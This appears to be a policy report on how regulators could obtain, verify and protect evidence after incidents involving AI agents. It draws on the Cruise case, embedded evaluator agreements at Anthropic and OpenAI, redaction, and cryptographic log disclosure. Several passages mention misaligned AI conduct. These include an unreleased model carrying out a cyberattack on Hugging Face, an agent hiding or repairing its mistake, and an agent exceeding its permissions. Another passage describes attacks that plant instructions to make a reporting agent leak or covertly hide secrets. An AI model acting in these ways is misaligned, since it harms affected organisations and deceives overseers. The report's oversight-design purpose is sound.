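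Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and concluded in January that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Its conclusion about intent is hard to reconcile with what Cruise admitted in November, even considering that the law firm focused on the meetings and the prosecutors on the written report. A review that a company commissions can gather a lot of useful evidence, but prosecutors are better placed to decide what the company's staff intended.

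The case also shows that handing over a recording is not enough. NHTSA had the video on the first day, but the official report, which other people would later read and count, remained wrong for a month. A company could similarly send a regulator several million tokens of an AI agent's transcript with a summary that leaves out the harmful step. The report should therefore describe every harmful action and cite where it occurs in the recording.

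### Codes and identifiers for AI agents

AI regulators could borrow much from these forms. If every report identified the model, harness and tool versions in the same way, a regulator could notice that 40 incidents at different companies involved the same model update, a pattern none of those companies could see alone. The two-part device identifier would suit agents well because it separates small fixes from changes that affect how a system behaves, but an agent would need a separate identifier for each main component.

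Specific questions also make omissions easier to punish. NHTSA's form required "post-crash" details, so Cruise could not argue that the dragging was outside the report's scope. The Commission's draft AI form requires only a general account of what went wrong. It could also require a description of what the agent did between the first harm and when someone stopped it, since an agent may try to hide or repair its mistake during that time.

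Codes for causes need more care. A regulator could add terms for a faulty tool, malicious instructions in a web page, or an agent exceeding its permissions, and it should accept "unknown" as an answer. Otherwise a company under pressure to fill in the form may guess, and the guess will look like a finding once it is in a database. Recording who chose each code and which log supports it would help a later investigator revise the choice.

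None of this works against a company that controls the data and chooses the wrong code, or never files a report. Cruise could have completed every field of the form correctly without mentioning the dragging in its crash. The useful checks in these industries came from people outside the company: doctors who report to the authority, police who attend a crash, and officials at one agency who have seen a video that another agency has not. For AI agents, the closest equivalents are the deployer, the model provider and the services the agent used. A regulator could invite reports from all of them and match the reports by a shared incident number.

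Having more reporters could also make them more cautious about what they write. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that systems rarely combine learning and punishment successfully, because people hold back if a candid report could lead to a fine, and suggests that the two purposes may need separate systems. Cruise was punished for what it concealed. If a regulator likewise penalises false and missing reports far more heavily than honest accounts of failure, companies have a reason to include the most damaging details.

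## Who checks the evidence and what may be withheld

NHTSA had Cruise's video on the first day, yet Cruise's written report stayed wrong for a month. Someone with enough time, skill and authority has to compare the evidence with the report. For an incident involving an AI agent, that person could be an official, an auditor, a judge or an outside researcher working inside the company.

| Checker | Who sets the scope | Can it compel evidence? | Main weakness |
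|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's staff | The regulator, within its legal powers | Yes | Few experts, and its own oversight may be in question |
| Auditor | The law or a contract | Usually not, but it can refuse to sign | The company usually pays |
| Court | The parties and the judge | Yes | Slow, and someone has to sue or prosecute first |
| Embedded evaluator | The company and the evaluator | No | The company controls the terms |

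Auditors are most useful before an incident. An auditor could send test emails through an agent and check that the mail gateway records them all, months before anyone needs the log. But even an experienced auditor can accept weak evidence. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had reportedly relied on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly, much as an auditor might rely on an agent's own log instead of the mail gateway's.

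Courts are slow, but they can overrule a company that tries to withhold too much. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), from a copyright case, criticizes "an epidemic of oversealing" on both sides. The judge had first refused every pending request to keep material secret, then let the parties try again with narrower redactions. The January order approved redactions only from the latest versions and refused any it did not expressly approve. A similarly neutral judge could review redactions in incident reports, since a company has little reason to redact sparingly if nobody checks its choices.

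### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request technical access, including to the source code. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

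With this access, the Office could rerun an agent thousands of times to see how often it repeats a harmful action. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a provider could dispute a demand for access to an unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

National authorities are in a weaker position for now. Article 21 entitles them to the automatic logs of a high-risk system on request, but the EU has postponed that part of the Act. Until it applies, they have to rely on more general powers to request documents.

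The AI Office also has to protect those who give it evidence. The Commission's draft procedures for cases about AI systems include "access to the file", which lets a company see the evidence against it. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's safeguards for that access but recommends stronger protection for third parties who supply information. Such protection could matter a lot to a deployer, which may depend on the provider's model and hesitate to hand over a transcript that incriminates the provider.

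### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is a safety lab that does this work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates of the attack support it.

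Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

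Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

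OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks on site from early December. They can study selected models, internal tests and many transcripts. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

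Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under unusual terms for staff interviews, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo establishes the same fact independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

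| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the internal risk team | Selected models and records | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What it can publish | Its own reports, with no company veto | Findings on released models only | Two reports, with limits on what staff say |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
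| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay makes sense if a report describes a security vulnerability that OpenAI has not yet fixed, but the regulator should receive findings about a serious incident immediately.

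Transluce's limit to released models would be a serious problem in an incident inquiry, because the same rule would have barred the August investigators from publishing their findings about the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation under review.

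NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but considers the promise unmet. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

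These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post describing the results.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners are stationed permanently in the largest banks. The comparison accurately describes daily access, but bank examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot negotiate what they may look at. IT之家 reports that critics see potential conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation.

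### What redaction can conceal

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to keep certain details from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep them from an inspector with a duty of confidentiality.

A redacted document can mislead even if every remaining sentence is true. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

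In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers know about this difference because METR could discuss it. A note in the review explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

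Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on evaluators' private judgment. She argues that outsiders need to see the evidence to develop standards, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Her objection is weaker when the question is whether an agent sent an email, which an inspector can check against a gateway's log. It is much stronger when the question is why the agent sent it, because two competent investigators could read the same transcript differently.

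### Personal data, secrets and security

A full transcript may contain customers' names, medical details and private messages from people who never used the agent. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Companies can still preserve evidence, because the GDPR lets them process personal data to meet a legal obligation and refuse to erase data they need for that obligation or for a legal claim. But a vague logging duty makes it hard to show which data is necessary, so a law that names the required records would help both investigators and privacy lawyers.

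Trade secrets are easier to protect when evidence is inspected than when it is published. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information, including source code, and to request only what they strictly need. Security is a harder problem, because a hacking agent's transcript may contain working passwords or instructions for exploiting an unpatched flaw, and each extra copy gives attackers another chance to steal them.

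Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026). A regulator that plans to store transcripts would need precautions at least this strict.

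Pustozerova and colleagues describe attacks on the reports themselves. A competitor could provoke a revealing report by planting malicious instructions where a rival's agent will read them. An attacker could also trick an agent that helps write the report into including secrets, or into hiding them in harmless-looking text. Long reports offer more places to hide them.

Publishing only totals does not fully solve this. Suppose a regulator publishes the number of affected users once it has five reports in a category. A company files four false reports of 10 users each, and its rival files one real report. If the published total is 1,040, the company can subtract its 40 and learn that the rival's incident affected 1,000 users. The regulator could check who is filing and add a little random noise to published totals, though noise makes small numbers less useful.

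For public versions, the same paper recommends broad categories instead of narrative text, with enough reports in each category to hide any one company's identity. It would allow more detail for reproducing an incident or for a court case. The Cruise case shows the risk of this approach, because a list of categories could easily have obscured the dragging. Pairing a detailed confidential report with a coarse public version avoids most of that risk.

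### Handing over part of a log

A company can disclose selected log entries and still prove that they come from a version of the log it committed to earlier. For example, if a regulator needs 60 of the 10,000 entries in an agent's log, the company can disclose those 60 and withhold the rest.

1. **Commit.** As the agent runs, the logging program adds a random number to each entry before hashing it, then builds a Merkle tree. The company deposits the root and the number of entries with an outside party.
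2. **Request.** After an incident, the regulator specifies what it needs, such as every payment and approval between 10:00 and 11:00.
3. **Disclose.** The company hands over the 60 entries, their random numbers and an inclusion proof for each.
4. **Verify.** The regulator recomputes the root from each proof and compares it with the deposited one.
5. **Inspect.** An inspector visits the company, recomputes the root from all 10,000 entries to confirm that this is the same log, and searches the 9,940 withheld entries for anything the request should have covered.

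The random numbers stop people from guessing hidden entries. An approval field might contain only "yes" or "no", so without a random number, anyone with the hash could work out the entry by trying both. Hashing each field separately also lets the company hide a patient's name while revealing the drug and the dose.

The first four steps show that the disclosed entries are authentic parts of the log, but not that the selection is fair. A hospital could disclose a pharmacist's approval of an order and withhold the next entry, in which the pharmacist cancels it. Each proof reveals the entry's position, so the regulator can see that another entry follows the approval but can't read it.

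The inspector's visit is therefore the most important step. Random checks could easily miss a few hidden entries, so the inspector should search the whole log with software the company did not supply, then read the entries around each disclosed action.

This arrangement keeps most personal data and secrets on the company's premises. But the regulator must then rely on one inspector's account of most of the log, so a second inspector should be able to repeat the search. The company would have to keep the log unchanged until the case closes.

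### Electronic records in court

The EU's eIDAS regulation (910/2014) sets the legal effect of electronic signatures, seals and timestamps. Courts cannot reject one as evidence solely because it is electronic. "Qualified" versions, which come from providers that meet EU requirements and appear on official lists, have stronger legal effect.

| Qualified tool | What the law presumes or grants |
|---|---|
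| Signature, made by a person | The same effect as a handwritten signature |
| Seal, made by a company or other organisation | The data are unaltered and come from that organisation |
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data are unaltered since then |
| Ledger, added in 2024 | The entries are unaltered and in the right order |

An opponent can challenge these presumptions but has to produce evidence against them. An ordinary hash chain gets no such presumption, so a company may need an expert to explain to the court why it should trust the chain. In the EU, the company could cheaply avoid that argument by getting a qualified timestamp on each deposited root. None of these presumptions covers whether the content is true.

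The British Post Office scandal shows the risk of courts presuming that computer records are reliable. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because the Horizon computer system showed money missing from their branches. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

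The defendants could rarely supply that evidence, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of Horizon's faults. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Hashing the accounts would not have exposed false figures already in them. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

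An employee could face the same problem after an incident involving an AI agent. In Zhao's email case, an investigator who presumed the agent's log was reliable might have blamed an employee for an approval that the authorisation server never recorded. A company that relies on a log should therefore have to disclose known faults in the harness, who could write to or alter the log, and the results of its latest completeness test. The employee should also be able to see this material.

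### Mandatory investigations and safe harbours

GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those that occur during training, testing or internal use. It argues in a policy brief that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. The EU does not currently require an outside investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI would require both, along with a plan to fix the failure and a later check that the developer had followed it.

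The brief also recommends trying safe harbours, which protect a company from certain penalties if it reports early and honestly. Protection from all liability would be too generous to a company whose agent had injured someone. A narrower safe harbour could waive fines for some breaches that a prompt report reveals, if the company has preserved its records, and withdraw the waiver if the report is false.

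The case for lighter duties comes partly from the industry. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the root cause by then. It adds that broad definitions could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and that companies may share less if sharing exposes them to penalties. The Forum therefore prefers voluntary channels for near misses.

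The objection about deadlines is right about explanations, but a company can preserve its records on the first day without knowing what went wrong, and leave the cause blank in its first notice. The selected log entries, the reruns and the explanation can follow over weeks or months, with a deadline for each.

Near misses are a harder case. The Forum says voluntary sharing among its members has led to concrete security improvements. However, this sharing gives regulators no record of what members chose not to share. A reasonable compromise would require companies to preserve evidence of serious near misses and send a short confidential notice, with full reports only on request.

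Small firms have a stronger complaint, because lawyers, redaction and investigation are expensive even though disk space and checkpoints cost little for text-based agents. A small deployer could not afford the $400,000 of model use in the Hugging Face inquiry, and it may not know how its harness writes logs. Regulators could publish free checking tools, pay for the detailed analysis in serious cases, and require harness makers to include basic logging. Exempting firms by size would be less sensible, since a five-person firm can run an agent that makes payments for thousands of customers.

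The worry about candour applies mostly to people. An engineer may write a less frank account if a prosecutor could read it, but a harness records tool calls automatically. The company can still switch logging off, so the law has to make the basic records compulsory. Any safe harbour could then focus on staff interviews and the company's own analysis, as aviation law protects pilots who report their mistakes.
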